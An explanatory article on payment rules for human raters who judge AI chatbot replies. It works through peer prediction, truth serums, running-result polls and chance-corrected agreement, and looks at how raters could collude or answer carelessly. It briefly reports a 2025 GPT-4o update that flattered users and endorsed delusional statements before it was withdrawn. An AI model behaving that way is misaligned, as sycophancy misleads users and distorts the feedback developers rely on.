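# Paying crowds to judge AI outputs: incentive schemes for opinion polls and the risk of collusion

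## What a paid poll on AI outputs measures, and why respondents are scored against one another

Companies that build AI chatbots pay large numbers of people to judge the chatbots' replies. A rater says which of two replies to the same request is better, scores a single reply on a scale, or says whether it is acceptable. Developers use these judgements to train new models and measure existing ones. Many of the questions have no answer key, so developers cannot simply mark the raters' work. Economists and computer scientists met a similar problem in the 2000s when they studied online opinion polls and reputation systems. One of their proposals was peer-based payment, which pays each respondent according to how their answer compares with other respondents' answers. This can make honesty the best choice for someone who acts alone, but it also gives respondents a reason to coordinate, because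 each person's fee depends on what the others say.

### From a judgement to a trained model

Human judgements enter training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. First, raters compare pairs of replies, or sometimes score single ones. The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a reply and returns a higher number for replies that raters would tend to prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot's language model so that its replies score highly on the reward model.

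The fitting stage usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set out for this purpose. If two replies have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A reply that scores one point more than its rival should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The raters' answers affect the chatbot only through those scores, so training will push it towards any systematic error in the answers.

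In April 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed delusional statements. It withdrew the update four days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Nothing in that explanation involves dishonest raters. Even sincere answers can mislead a developer if the question doesn't cover what the developer cares about.

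Ratings can also be used only for measurement. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a passage in which Google told the Guardian that its contracted raters' scores help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models. In that case, a false answer distorts the measurement and affects a model only if someone acts on that measurement.

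What a poll measures depends on whose opinion the organiser wants. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project, as a case where raters stood in for the researchers. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out many applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such an organiser can check answers against its own view, at least for as many items as it has time to judge. An organiser that wants to know what the raters or the public think has no such standard.

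### How raters earn their fee at present

Most of this work pays by the hour. Mercor recruits raters for AI laboratories, and its *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* describes project-based contract work at hourly rates. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that Mercor pays $105 an hour on average, and $50 to "generalists" who review AI search output for errors.

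An hourly rate can work more like a price per task when the client caps the paid time for each one. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor says that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she and her colleagues got no pay for tasks that ran over. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report by the Communications Workers of America on data workers in the United States, also lists time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among workers' complaints. Under a time cap, a rater who reads slowly and thinks hard may earn less than one who skims.

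Quality control depends on inspection and the threat of dismissal. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several contractors had been dismissed from OpenAI projects for letting AI tools do their rating. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which draws on the same investigation, reports that some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Reviewers audit the others' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive phrasing or an unusually fast turnaround. Their instructions forbid automatic AI detectors as unreliable.

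No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it pays raters by comparing their answers with one another's. That is weak evidence that nobody does it, since raters sign non-disclosure agreements and job postings seldom name the developer. But there are reasons to expect it to be rare. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists several obstacles: the schemes need shared prior beliefs or plenty of data, real people may not reason as the theory assumes, and a complicated payment rule can add noise to the answers. The chapter concludes that simpler checks, such as measuring agreement between raters or planting questions with known answers, are often more practical for RLHF. A supplier that drops raters for disagreeing too often with their colleagues is arguably already using a crude form of peer-based payment, because raters must agree with others to keep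 getting work.

Research is somewhat ahead of practice. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose paying RLHF raters based on their agreement with peers, though according to the abstract they still hope to prove the scheme's main guarantees. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies similar ideas to evaluating and training language models without human raters.

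### Why a flat fee invites careless answers

Liu and colleagues model a rater who chooses a level of commitment θ between 0 and 1, which the developer cannot observe. The rater's benefit is the value of the payment minus the burden of the effort that θ requires. Under a flat fee, the payment does not depend on θ, so the rater does best by making the least effort that will not get them dismissed. In practice, conscience and pride in the work may keep θ higher.

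In one version of the model, θ is the probability that the rater considers the item; otherwise the rater picks at random. Suppose 70% of attentive raters would prefer reply A to reply B. If raters are attentive only half the time, A wins 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60% of comparisons. Random answers move every result towards an even split, so the reward model learns that A is only slightly better than B. International Business Times summarises an investigation in which one contractor, who has trained models for several firms, said they "either pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or pick the worst output on purpose. This is one person's account and doesn't show how common the habit is.

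The developer has trouble telling such a person from an honest dissenter. Two careful people may disagree about which of two replies is better, so an unusual answer is weaker evidence of carelessness than it would be if raters were labeling photographs of cats and dogs. The developer also can't judge a rater by how the finished model performs, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the training data mix answers from many sources, human and machine. *Users as Annotators* (2025) offers one partial remedy. It shows ordinary chatbot users replies from two models of known unequal strength and treats their choices as evidence of how reliable they are. This works when the better reply is predictable in advance, but the developer has the least need for raters' opinions on those comparisons.

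### Whether there is an opinion to pay for

All this assumes that an attentive rater has an opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have none, or only one they assembled on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions about issues they had no view on, then gave different answers a few months later.

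The researchers looked for the same inconsistency in two public datasets of AI feedback. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, they identified 44 cases in which one person had scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful users' requests are. On three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a rewording of it at 0.

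They then used PluriHarms again to test whether this instability changes a group's verdict. For each rater and each theme of harm, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated an inconsistency ratio by dividing the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance of the same rater's scores on randomly chosen sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the person scores prompts on one theme no more alike than prompts picked at random. For every prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters, about as many as a small annotation project might use, and noted whether the majority put the harm above the midpoint of the scale. They made the same draws from only the more consistent raters. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters scored harm 13 points higher on average, so the errors did not cancel out.

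The filter kept only raters below the median ratio, so it removed half of the panel. According to the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flipped when the draws came only from the consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came only from the inconsistent half. The reported 18.6% could be 17 prompts out of about 91 or all 28 out of about 150, so it is unclear whether the percentage describes one filter or two. Because prompts within a theme differ in severity, the ratio also makes a rater who carefully separates mild requests from grave ones look less consistent than one who condemns them all alike. The data are narrow too, since *PluriHarms* (2026) had raters in the United States judge English-language prompts, not model replies. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

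Even a much smaller figure would matter to anyone who pays for answers. A fee can motivate people to report opinions they already have, but people without an opinion who are paid for answering well will base their answers on something else, perhaps a guess at what others will say. The inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so screening for attention doesn't fully solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option that raters can choose without penalty. A poll with peer-based payments would then need to pay for "unsure" too, but little enough that people with an opinion don't choose it. The flipped labels also show that the choice of who stays in the panel can change the result. A payment rule that drives away some kinds of respondent will have that effect even if everyone who remains is honest.

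### The reply poll and what its respondents believe

Suppose that respondents do have opinions, and an organiser shows many of them the same chatbot reply and asks each whether it is acceptable, yes or no. The numbers for this poll come from *Incentives for Expressing Opinions in Online Polls* (Jurca and Faltings, 2008), which used the example of a poll asking whether the American economy would enter a recession without cuts in interest rates. They chose that question because nobody could check the answer if the central bank did cut rates. The acceptability of a chatbot reply is even harder to check, because the organiser wants to learn the spread of opinion itself.

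Let ω be the share of the population that would honestly say yes. Nobody knows ω, but everyone holds the same beliefs about it before looking at the reply. Economists call these shared beliefs a common prior. Here the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters 6 and 3, which act like a tally of six earlier yes answers and three earlier no answers. Its density is proportional to ω⁵(1 − ω)², and its mean is 6/(6 + 3), or two thirds.

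Each respondent then reads the reply and privately forms an opinion, called the respondent's signal. The signal is also weak evidence about everyone else's opinions. If the true share of yes opinions is ω, a respondent has probability ω of thinking yes. By Bayes's rule, a respondent who thinks yes therefore multiplies the prior density by ω, which gives a density proportional to ω⁶(1 − ω)², or Beta(7, 3). A respondent who thinks no multiplies it by 1 − ω instead and gets Beta(6, 4), so each person in effect adds their own opinion to the tally.

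| Respondent | Belief about the share of yes | Expected yes | Expected no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the reply | Beta(6, 3) | 67% | 33% |
| Privately thinks yes | Beta(7, 3) | 70% | 30% |
| Privately thinks no | Beta(6, 4) | 60% | 40% |

Jurca and Faltings write that the second respondent expects "around 40%" of answers to be yes. This must be a mistake, since 40% is the share of no answers under Beta(6, 4), and their payment calculations use 60%. Both respondents expect a majority for yes and disagree only about its size. Laboratory experiments have found that people overestimate how popular their own choices are, which gives some support to the assumption that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think.

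A peer-based payment uses the difference in how respondents expect others to answer. Here, a respondent who thinks yes sees a 70% chance that another respondent will say yes, while one who thinks no sees a 60% chance. The organiser picks another respondent's answer, called the reference report, and pays a prize if the two answers match, so answering the poll means choosing between a bet on "yes" and a bet on "no". With a prize of $1 on each, the bets are worth 70 and 30 cents to the respondent who thinks yes, and 60 and 40 cents to the one who thinks no, so both would say yes. If the organiser raises the prize on "no" to $2, that bet becomes worth 60 cents to the first respondent and 80 cents to the second, and each does best by giving their real opinion. The expected gain from honesty, called the truth-telling margin, is 10 cents for the first and 20 cents for the second. Finding suitable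 prizes is harder when the organiser does not know what respondents believe.

Such a rule depends on opinions being correlated. Suppose everyone already knew that two thirds of the population would say yes. A respondent's own opinion would then be no evidence of what others think, so people on both sides would have the same expectations about the answer they are scored against. Honesty earns more only if "yes" brings a higher expected fee than "no" for someone who thinks yes, and a lower one for someone who thinks no. But when both have the same expectations, the difference between the two expected fees is the same for both, whatever the table of prizes, so the rule cannot reward both for honesty.

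Weak correlation causes trouble well before that point. With a prior of Beta(α, β), the gap between the two respondents' expectations is 1/(α + β + 1), which is 1/10 in the reply poll. If the respondents had started from Beta(600, 300), with the same average but far more confidence, the gap would be about a tenth of a percentage point, and the organiser would need much larger prizes to keep the same margins. Peer-based payment therefore suits questions on which people are unsure what others think, provided they can learn something about it from their own reaction.

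Respondents' opinions may also correlate for reasons other than the reply's quality. If a confident tone sways most readers in the same direction, their opinions will agree, and the payment will reward them for reporting that shared reaction. Their honest reports then measure how the reply strikes people, but not whether it deserves that reaction.

### Equilibrium, truthful and otherwise

The betting argument assumed that the person who gave the reference report was honest. Game theorists handle such assumptions with the idea of an equilibrium, in which nobody could expect to earn more by changing only their own way of answering. With prizes of $1 and $2, the reply poll has a truthful equilibrium, because if everyone else reports their signal, each respondent can expect to earn the most by doing the same.

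The same prizes allow other equilibria. Suppose every respondent says "no" without reading the reply. Anyone who switched to "yes" would be certain to lose the bet, so nobody switches, and everyone collects $2. This is an uninformative equilibrium, because the answers do not depend on the signals and would be the same for a good reply and a bad one. Respondents can reach it without communicating, as long as each expects the others to say "no".

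A proof that honesty is an equilibrium therefore shows only that no one can gain by being dishonest while everyone else is honest. It does not rule out several people gaining by being dishonest together. Jurca and Faltings exclude that possibility by assuming that each person answers at most once and that nobody communicates before reporting. An organiser who recruits thousands of strangers online cannot be very confident of enforcing either condition.

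### Two reasons to give a false answer

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that people who label data for RLHF may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. When designing a payment, it helps to sort these people by what they stand to gain. Some give false answers because of the fee, either because they have found an answer that pays better than the truth or because they want the same money for less work. Examples include a rater who clicks at random under a flat fee and a group that agrees to say "no" to everything. The organiser controls the fee and can in principle change it until honest answers pay the most.

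Others have an outside stake, meaning they gain from the poll's result. Jurca and Faltings noted that people asked about interest rates might answer to get their preferred policy adopted. A respondent to the reply poll might work for a competing developer, or might want chatbots to refuse more requests. Such a person weighs the fee against a gain that the organiser cannot see and may not be able to guess. With the prizes above, someone who privately finds the reply acceptable gives up 10 cents in expectation by answering "no". If lowering the reply's rating is worth a dollar to them, the payment will not stop them, so the organiser needs to limit how far a single answer can move the result.

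## Payment rules for a single question

Suppose respondents have no outside stake in the reply poll's result. The organiser still has to decide what each combination of answers should pay. Respondents who privately find the reply acceptable (approvers) expect 70% of other people to say yes, while the rest (objectors) expect 60%. When a rule scores an answer against one reference report, respondents do better on average by saying yes if they expect more than a certain share of yes answers, called the break-even share, and by saying no if they expect less. Both groups therefore gain from honesty only if the break-even share is between 60% and 70%. The four rules below differ mainly in how they set the break-even share within that range and in what the organiser must know to do so.

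### Output agreement

Output agreement pays a fixed sum for matching the reference report and nothing otherwise. When the prizes for yes and no are equal, the break-even share is 50%, so the $1 prizes in the previous section led objectors to say yes too. The poll would then show unanimous approval of a reply that a third of the population may dislike.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, gave the same warning about sellers on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If the site paid buyers for agreeing with each other, this buyer would expect to earn more by not reporting the problem.

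Equal prizes do work when people expect to be in the majority whatever they think. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) uses the example of a plumber who is probably good but might be bad. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their customers and bad ones only 15%. A dissatisfied customer concludes that this plumber is probably bad and expects 61% of other customers to be dissatisfied too, so equal prizes would be enough to make the complaint worthwhile. The ESP Game, which collected image labels by giving players points for typing the same word, benefited from a similar effect, since a player who sees a dog can expect others to see one. Output agreement might therefore suit a poll on whether a chatbot's reply is in French, but it is a poor way to find out about minority opinions.

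### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues proposed treating each answer as a forecast of the reference report. In the reply poll, a "yes" counts as forecasting a 70% chance that the other person will say yes, and a "no" counts as forecasting a 60% chance. The organiser scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their highest expected score when the forecast matches their real belief. One example is the logarithmic rule, in which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other person's actual answer.

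An objector who says "no" expects a score of 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.673. Saying "yes" would lower the expected score slightly, to 0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3 = −0.696. The organiser can multiply every score by the same positive number and add a constant without changing which answer is best. Multiplying by 4.6 and adding 5.54 gives, to within rounding, the payments that Jurca and Faltings worked out for these beliefs, shown here in dollars.

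| Respondent's answer | If the reference report is "no" | If the reference report is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 1.30 | 3.20 |
| "Yes" | 0 | 3.90 |

An objector now expects 0.4 × 1.30 + 0.6 × 3.20 = $2.44 from "no" and 0.6 × 3.90 = $2.34 from "yes". An approver expects 0.7 × 3.90 = $2.73 from "yes" and 0.3 × 1.30 + 0.7 × 3.20 = $2.63 from "no". Each gains 10 cents by answering honestly. Two thirds of respondents should be approvers, so the average fee is about $2.63.

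Jurca and Faltings then used a computer to search for the cheapest payments with the same margin. These were $1.30 for matching on "no", 70 cents for matching on "yes" and nothing for a mismatch. Objectors expect 0.4 × 1.30 = 52 cents from answering honestly and 0.6 × 0.70 = 42 cents from lying. For approvers the figures are 0.7 × 0.70 = 49 cents and 0.3 × 1.30 = 39 cents. The average fee is only 50 cents.

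The logarithmic payments cost more because they add $3.20 whenever the reference report is yes, whatever the respondent said. This costs the organiser about $2.13 per answer without affecting anyone's choice of answer. In both sets of payments, "yes" earns 70 cents more than "no" if the reference report is yes, and $1.30 less if it is no. The two answers therefore have the same expected payment when the chance of a yes reference report is 65%, halfway between what approvers and objectors expect.

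The cheap payments involve more luck. An honest objector can expect to earn nothing 60% of the time, which may be hard to explain to a contractor. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each answer against several reference reports and paying the average. With enough reports, "yes" would earn close to 70 cents times the share of people who said yes, and "no" would earn close to $1.30 times the share who said no. The expected fee stays the same, and the only remaining uncertainty is about the overall result.

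A 10-cent margin also gives raters little reason to read carefully. Someone who says "yes" without looking at the reply expects two thirds of 70 cents, or about 47 cents, against 50 cents for someone who reads it and answers honestly. Reading adds only about 3 cents because it changes the answer only for the third of respondents who turn out to object. The logarithmic payments add the same 3 cents but cost the organiser five times as much. If reading takes 10 cents' worth of effort, the organiser has to more than triple the prizes to make it worthwhile. Miller and colleagues prove that multiplying the payments by a large enough number always makes the effort worthwhile, provided the other raters do their work. They also mention that staff at the news site Slashdot, where moderators earned "karma" points, had noticed people rating comments faster than anyone could read them.

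### The cost of guessing beliefs

Suppose now that the organiser's estimates of what approvers and objectors expect could each be wrong by two percentage points. An approver might expect only 68% yes and an objector as much as 62%, and the prizes have to work for both. To keep the 10-cent margin, the organiser must pay about $2.17 for matching on "no" and $1.17 for matching on "yes", and the average fee rises to 83 cents. Jurca and Faltings give these prizes as 2.1 and 1.1, which would leave an approver who expects 68% yes with a margin of just under 8 cents.

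If the possible error is ε, the prizes that keep this margin are

0.13 / (0.1 − 2ε) for matching on "no", and 0.07 / (0.1 − 2ε) for matching on "yes".

The denominator is the smallest gap that might remain between the two groups' expectations. With an error of four points, the prizes rise to $6.50 and $3.50. With an error of five points, an approver and an objector could both expect 65%, and no prizes would work for both. The very confident prior from the previous section, Beta(600, 300), would require prizes of about $120 and $60 for the same margin, even if the organiser knew the beliefs exactly.

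Miller and colleagues suggest estimating respondents' beliefs from past ratings. For a chatbot, the organiser might look at how opinion divided on thousands of earlier replies. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that this assumes the past answers were honest. If people were already honest without the payment rule, the organiser doesn't need it, and if they weren't, their answers are a poor guide to what honest people believe. An organiser could get around this by paying a small group to answer under close supervision and using only their ratings for the estimate. But those ratings would show how opinion divides, and the payments depend on how respondents think it divides. Respondents who have never seen the ratings could easily be wrong by more than two points.

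Jurca and Faltings (2011) proved in *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions* that no single set of prizes works for all beliefs if the payment depends only on the respondent's answer, a reference report and the public record of earlier answers. The reply poll gives a simple version of their argument. An approver in the poll starts with a tally of six yes and three no and ends with seven and three. In another population that starts with seven yes and two no, an objector also ends with seven and three. These two people expect the same of the reference report, so whatever the prizes are, the same answer is the better bet for both. That leaves one of them with no reason to be honest, the objector if the answer is "yes" or the approver if it is "no".

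An organiser who doesn't know respondents' beliefs can get around this by asking for more than an answer, as in the Bayesian truth serum, or by accepting some answers that aren't honest, as in a poll with a public running result.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, who published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004, had respondents give their own answer and also predict how everyone's answers would divide. The organiser keeps all of this secret until the poll closes. Each respondent then gets a score that combines a reward for the answer with a penalty for errors in the prediction:

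ln(x / g) + x_yes × ln(e_yes / x_yes) + x_no × ln(e_no / x_no)

Here x is the final share of people who gave the same answer as the respondent, and g is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. The final shares of yes and no are x_yes and x_no, and the respondent's predictions for them are e_yes and e_no. The term ln(x / g) is positive when the respondent's answer is more common than people predicted. The other two terms add up to zero if the respondent's prediction is exactly right and to a negative number otherwise.

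Honesty earns more because people on each side expect their own answer to be more common than respondents predict on average. Objectors expect 40% of answers to be no. They expect most other respondents to be approvers, who will predict only 30%, which would bring the average prediction for "no" to about 34%. Approvers expect 70% of answers to be yes and, by the same reasoning, an average prediction of about 67%. The organiser does not need to know these numbers, because respondents supply them, but all respondents must start from the same prior.

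Suppose a large reply poll ends at 65% yes after everyone has answered and predicted honestly. The geometric mean of the predictions is 66.3% for yes and 33.2% for no. "No" is therefore the surprisingly common answer even though it lost, because its actual share of 35% is higher than predicted. People who answered no score about 0.053 for their answer, and those who answered yes score about −0.020. Both groups lose between 0.005 and 0.006 for their predictions.

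An approver would have scored higher in this poll by lying, but could not have known that in advance. "Yes" scores higher than "no" if the poll ends above about 67% "yes", and an approver thinks there is a 62% chance of that. Excluding the score for the prediction, an approver's expected score is 0.024 for "yes" and −0.211 for "no", while an objector's is 0.093 for "no" and −0.127 for "yes". The rule therefore rewards honesty on average, although some honest people would have earned more by lying.

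In this example, 65 approvers in every hundred lose 0.026 each and 35 objectors gain 0.048 each, so the total is zero. The total is always zero under this rule, so some respondents must lose. Jurca and Faltings doubt that people would join an opinion poll in which they might have to pay. The organiser could pay each respondent a flat fee to cover ordinary losses. But Witkowski and Parkes point out in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (2014) that the score has no lower limit, since a prediction of exactly 0% or 100% can bring a score of minus infinity.

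They also show that the rule can fail when few people take part. Their example has three respondents, and those with a favourable opinion expect 76% of others to share it. To score one respondent, the organiser calculates the share of favourable answers from just one other person's answer, with a small adjustment to avoid a share of zero. If that person's answer is favourable, the calculated share is two thirds. This is below the 76% that the same person predicted, so the favourable answer is treated as surprisingly rare even though the only person counted gave it. An honest respondent with a favourable opinion expects a total score of −0.45, while one who lies about it expects 0.30. With the same beliefs and a very large poll, the honest respondent expects 0.19 and the liar −0.24. The number of people needed depends on the prior, which the organiser is not supposed to know. This is a serious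 limitation for AI feedback, where perhaps five people judge each reply.

### A version for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes designed the robust Bayesian truth serum to work with as few as three people. Respondents again give an answer and a prediction, but the organiser uses them differently. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla take part in the reply poll, and Ben predicts that 60% will say yes. To work out Ana's fee, the organiser moves Ben's prediction up if Ana says yes and down if she says no. The size of the move is the distance from 60% to the nearer end of the scale, which is 40 points, so Ana's "yes" becomes a forecast of 100% and her "no" a forecast of 20%. The organiser then scores this forecast against Carla's answer.

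The marking uses the quadratic scoring rule, which gives a forecast y a score of 2y − y² if Carla says yes and 1 − y² if she says no. If Ana's belief is p, a forecast of y has an expected score (p − y)² lower than a forecast of p, so she wants the forecast nearest to her belief. Ana doesn't know what Ben predicted, but in each possible case she can add his opinion to her own and check whether honesty would be best.

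| Ben's prediction | Forecast if Ana says "yes" | Forecast if Ana says "no" | Ana's belief as an approver | Ana's belief as an objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (Ben is an objector) | 100% | 20% | 64% | 55% |
| 70% (Ben is an approver) | 100% | 40% | 73% | 64% |

If Ben predicted 60%, an approver's belief of 64% is closer to 100% than to 20%, and an objector's belief of 55% is closer to 20%. Honesty is also the better choice if he predicted 70%. Ben's prediction in effect sets the break-even share, which always falls between what Ana would believe as an approver and what she would believe as an objector. Witkowski and Parkes prove that this holds for any shared prior under which respondents' opinions are informative about one another.

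The same quadratic rule gives Ana a second score for her own prediction of Carla's answer. Her total is between 0 and 2, so she can't lose money. The organiser can score people in groups of three and publish each group's answers before the next group begins, whereas Prelec's rule requires secrecy until the end.

The robust rule costs more than paying for matches with known beliefs. In the reply poll, approvers expect to gain 0.04 points by answering honestly and objectors 0.08. To give everyone an expected gain of at least 10 cents, the organiser would have to pay about $2.48 per point. The average fee would then be about $3.65, seven times as much as the cheap peer-prediction payments. Slightly more than half of that fee is for the prediction, which the organiser could give less weight. The rule also works only for questions with two possible answers.

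Both truth serums assume that respondents share a prior, but people who judge chatbots may have had very different experiences with them. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes drop this assumption by having each person make a prediction before and after forming an opinion. In the reply poll, respondents could predict how many people will find the chatbot's answer acceptable, first after seeing only the user's request and again after reading the answer. The organiser can then infer each person's opinion without asking for it, because someone who moves from 67% to 70% must be an approver and someone who moves from 67% to 60% must be an objector. People can start from any prior, but they must state both predictions carefully enough for a shift of a few points to be reliable. That is a lot to expect of raters whose scores for the same reply can vary widely from one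 occasion to the next.

### A poll with a public running result

Jurca and Faltings wanted to avoid predictions altogether. In their poll, the organiser publishes the share of yes answers so far, R, and updates it after every answer. The current result determines the prizes for the next respondent:

- c × (1 − R) for matching the reference report on "yes";
- c × R for matching it on "no".

The constant c sets the general level of pay. The answer that has been rarer so far earns the larger prize. For a respondent who expects a share p of yes answers, the expected payment is p × c × (1 − R) for "yes" and (1 − p) × c × R for "no", assuming the reference report is honest. The first amount minus the second is c × (p − R), so "yes" pays more on average if the respondent thinks the public result is too low, and "no" pays more if they think it is too high.

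The break-even share is therefore the public result. If the result is 65% and c is $2, the prizes are 70 cents for "yes" and $1.30 for "no". These are the same as the cheap peer-prediction payments, and the organiser can set them without knowing anyone's beliefs.

At other results, some respondents do better by answering against their opinion. Jurca and Faltings prove that there is an equilibrium in which each person gives the answer that moves the public result closest to what they expect. If the result is well below 60%, both approvers and objectors think it too low, so they all say yes. If it is between 60% and 70%, they answer honestly, and if it is well above 70%, they all say no. Witkowski and Parkes do not count the rule as truthful because it allows these false answers. In their 2011 paper, Jurca and Faltings call this "helpful reporting", because the false answers move the public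 result towards what people believe.

The poll needs a starting value, so suppose the organiser begins the count with one yes and one no. At 50%, the prizes are equal, as in output agreement, and the first respondent says yes regardless of opinion. The result rises to 67%, which lies between 60% and 70%, so the second respondent is honest. If that person is an approver, the result rises to 75%. Later respondents can work out that the second answer was honest and take it into account, so approvers now expect 73% yes and objectors 64%. Since 75% is too high for both, the third respondent says no and the result drops to 60%. That is too low for both, so the fourth says yes. The result returns to 67% and the fifth respondent is honest. Of the first five answers, only the second and fifth reflect what respondents think of the reply.

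The second respondent would earn nothing if the third answer were the reference report, because the third respondent was certain to say no. Jurca and Faltings therefore let respondents choose to wait for a later reference report. An approver who answers "yes" when the result is 67% can name an upper limit, such as 70%, and the organiser will use the first answer given while the result is between 67% and 70%. In this sequence, that is the fifth answer, which is honest.

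Jurca and Faltings also prove that the public result converges to the true share of approvers as the number of answers grows. False answers push the result back into the range between what approvers and objectors expect. After t answers, one more answer moves the result by less than 1/t, so eventually no single answer can move it across the whole range. Honest answers inside the range then give later respondents new evidence, so their beliefs move towards the true share and the result follows. The proof treats the width of the range as fixed, although it shrinks with every honest answer. The result still converges in the reply poll because the steps shrink as well.

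The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Respondents must share a prior, update it by Bayes's rule and correctly identify which earlier answers were honest. They must each answer once, without talking to one another, and all follow this equilibrium rather than another. Seeing the public result must not change what they think of the reply, although someone who reads that 75% of others found it acceptable may well judge it more favorably. The theorem also concerns polls with very many respondents. With five people per reply, the published result could depend more on the starting value than on the respondents' opinions.

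Even in a large poll, honesty becomes less profitable as answers accumulate. The margin is c × (p − R) for an approver and c × (R − p) for an objector, so the two margins add up to c times the gap between their expectations. That gap shrinks from 10 percentage points at the start to one point after 90 honest answers. If c is $2, the margins then total two cents, so a late respondent gains almost nothing by reading the reply. The organiser could raise c as the poll goes on, but would then pay more for answers that contain less information.

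The 2011 paper extends the method to questions with more than two answers, such as which of several replies is best. It assumes that people who hold an opinion think it is more common than people with other opinions think it is. Respondents again avoid answers that are already much more common in the public result than they expect, and give their real opinion once the result is close to what they expect.

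The table compares the rules on the reply poll. Each fee is the average paid to honest respondents when approvers and objectors each earn at least 10 cents more by answering honestly. None of the rules removes the equilibria in which people ignore the reply and coordinate on an answer.

| Rule | What the organiser must know | What respondents must do | When honesty pays best, if others are honest | Average fee |
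|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Whether people expect their own opinion to be in the majority | Answer | Only if both approvers and objectors expect to be in the majority | No equal prize works in the reply poll |
| Peer prediction | What approvers and objectors expect, to within a few points | Answer | If the organiser's estimates are accurate enough | $0.50 with the cheapest payments; $2.63 with the logarithmic ones |
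| Bayesian truth serum | That respondents share a prior, but not what it is | Answer and predict the result | In large polls; with three or more people in the robust version | Scores total zero before any flat fee; $3.65 in the robust version |
| Running result | That respondents share a prior, but not what it is | Compare the public result with their own expectation, and sometimes answer against their opinion | While the public result lies between what approvers and objectors expect | $0.50 when the result is 65% |

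## Payment rules that compare answers across many questions

A rater on an AI feedback project usually judges many replies, but the rules in the previous section don't use this. With many answers from each person, the organiser can work out how often two raters would agree by chance, and pay only for agreement beyond that. Raters then don't have to predict anything, and giving the same answer to every question stops being profitable.

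Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, each say whether chatbot replies are acceptable. When both are honest, each says yes to 70% of replies, and they agree on 80% of the replies they both rate. Their answers to a reply they both rate then divide as follows.

| | Ben says yes | Ben says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana says yes | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Ana says no | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

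If Ana's and Ben's answers were statistically independent, the two would still agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of replies. Their opinions of the replies account for the other 22 percentage points of agreement.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, turned this into a payment rule for yes/no questions. In its simplest version, the organiser works out Ana's pay like this:

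1. Give Ana and Ben several replies each, with at least one in common.
2. Add a point if they give the same answer to the shared reply.
3. Pick another of Ana's replies and a different one of Ben's. Deduct a point if those two answers match.
4. Repeat this for each of Ana's replies and multiply the total by a price per point.

If both are honest, Ana expects 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22 points per reply. If both always say yes, they match on the shared reply and on the two different ones, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0. If only Ana always says yes, she still averages zero, because an honest Ben says yes to 70% of the shared replies and 70% of the others. She also averages zero if she tosses a coin instead, whatever its bias.

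The deduction compares answers about two different replies because honest raters tend to agree about the same reply, and the organiser doesn't want to penalise that agreement. Each of Ana's answers must also count towards deductions as often as it counts towards rewards. If an answer could win a point but never lose one, Ana would be paid as she is under output agreement, where she earns most by giving the popular answer.

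In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, every item is truly good or bad, though the organiser can't see which. A rater who makes an effort judges it correctly with probability p, and one who makes none is right half the time. If h is the share of items that are truly good, an honest rater expects

2 × (2p − 1)² × h × (1 − h)

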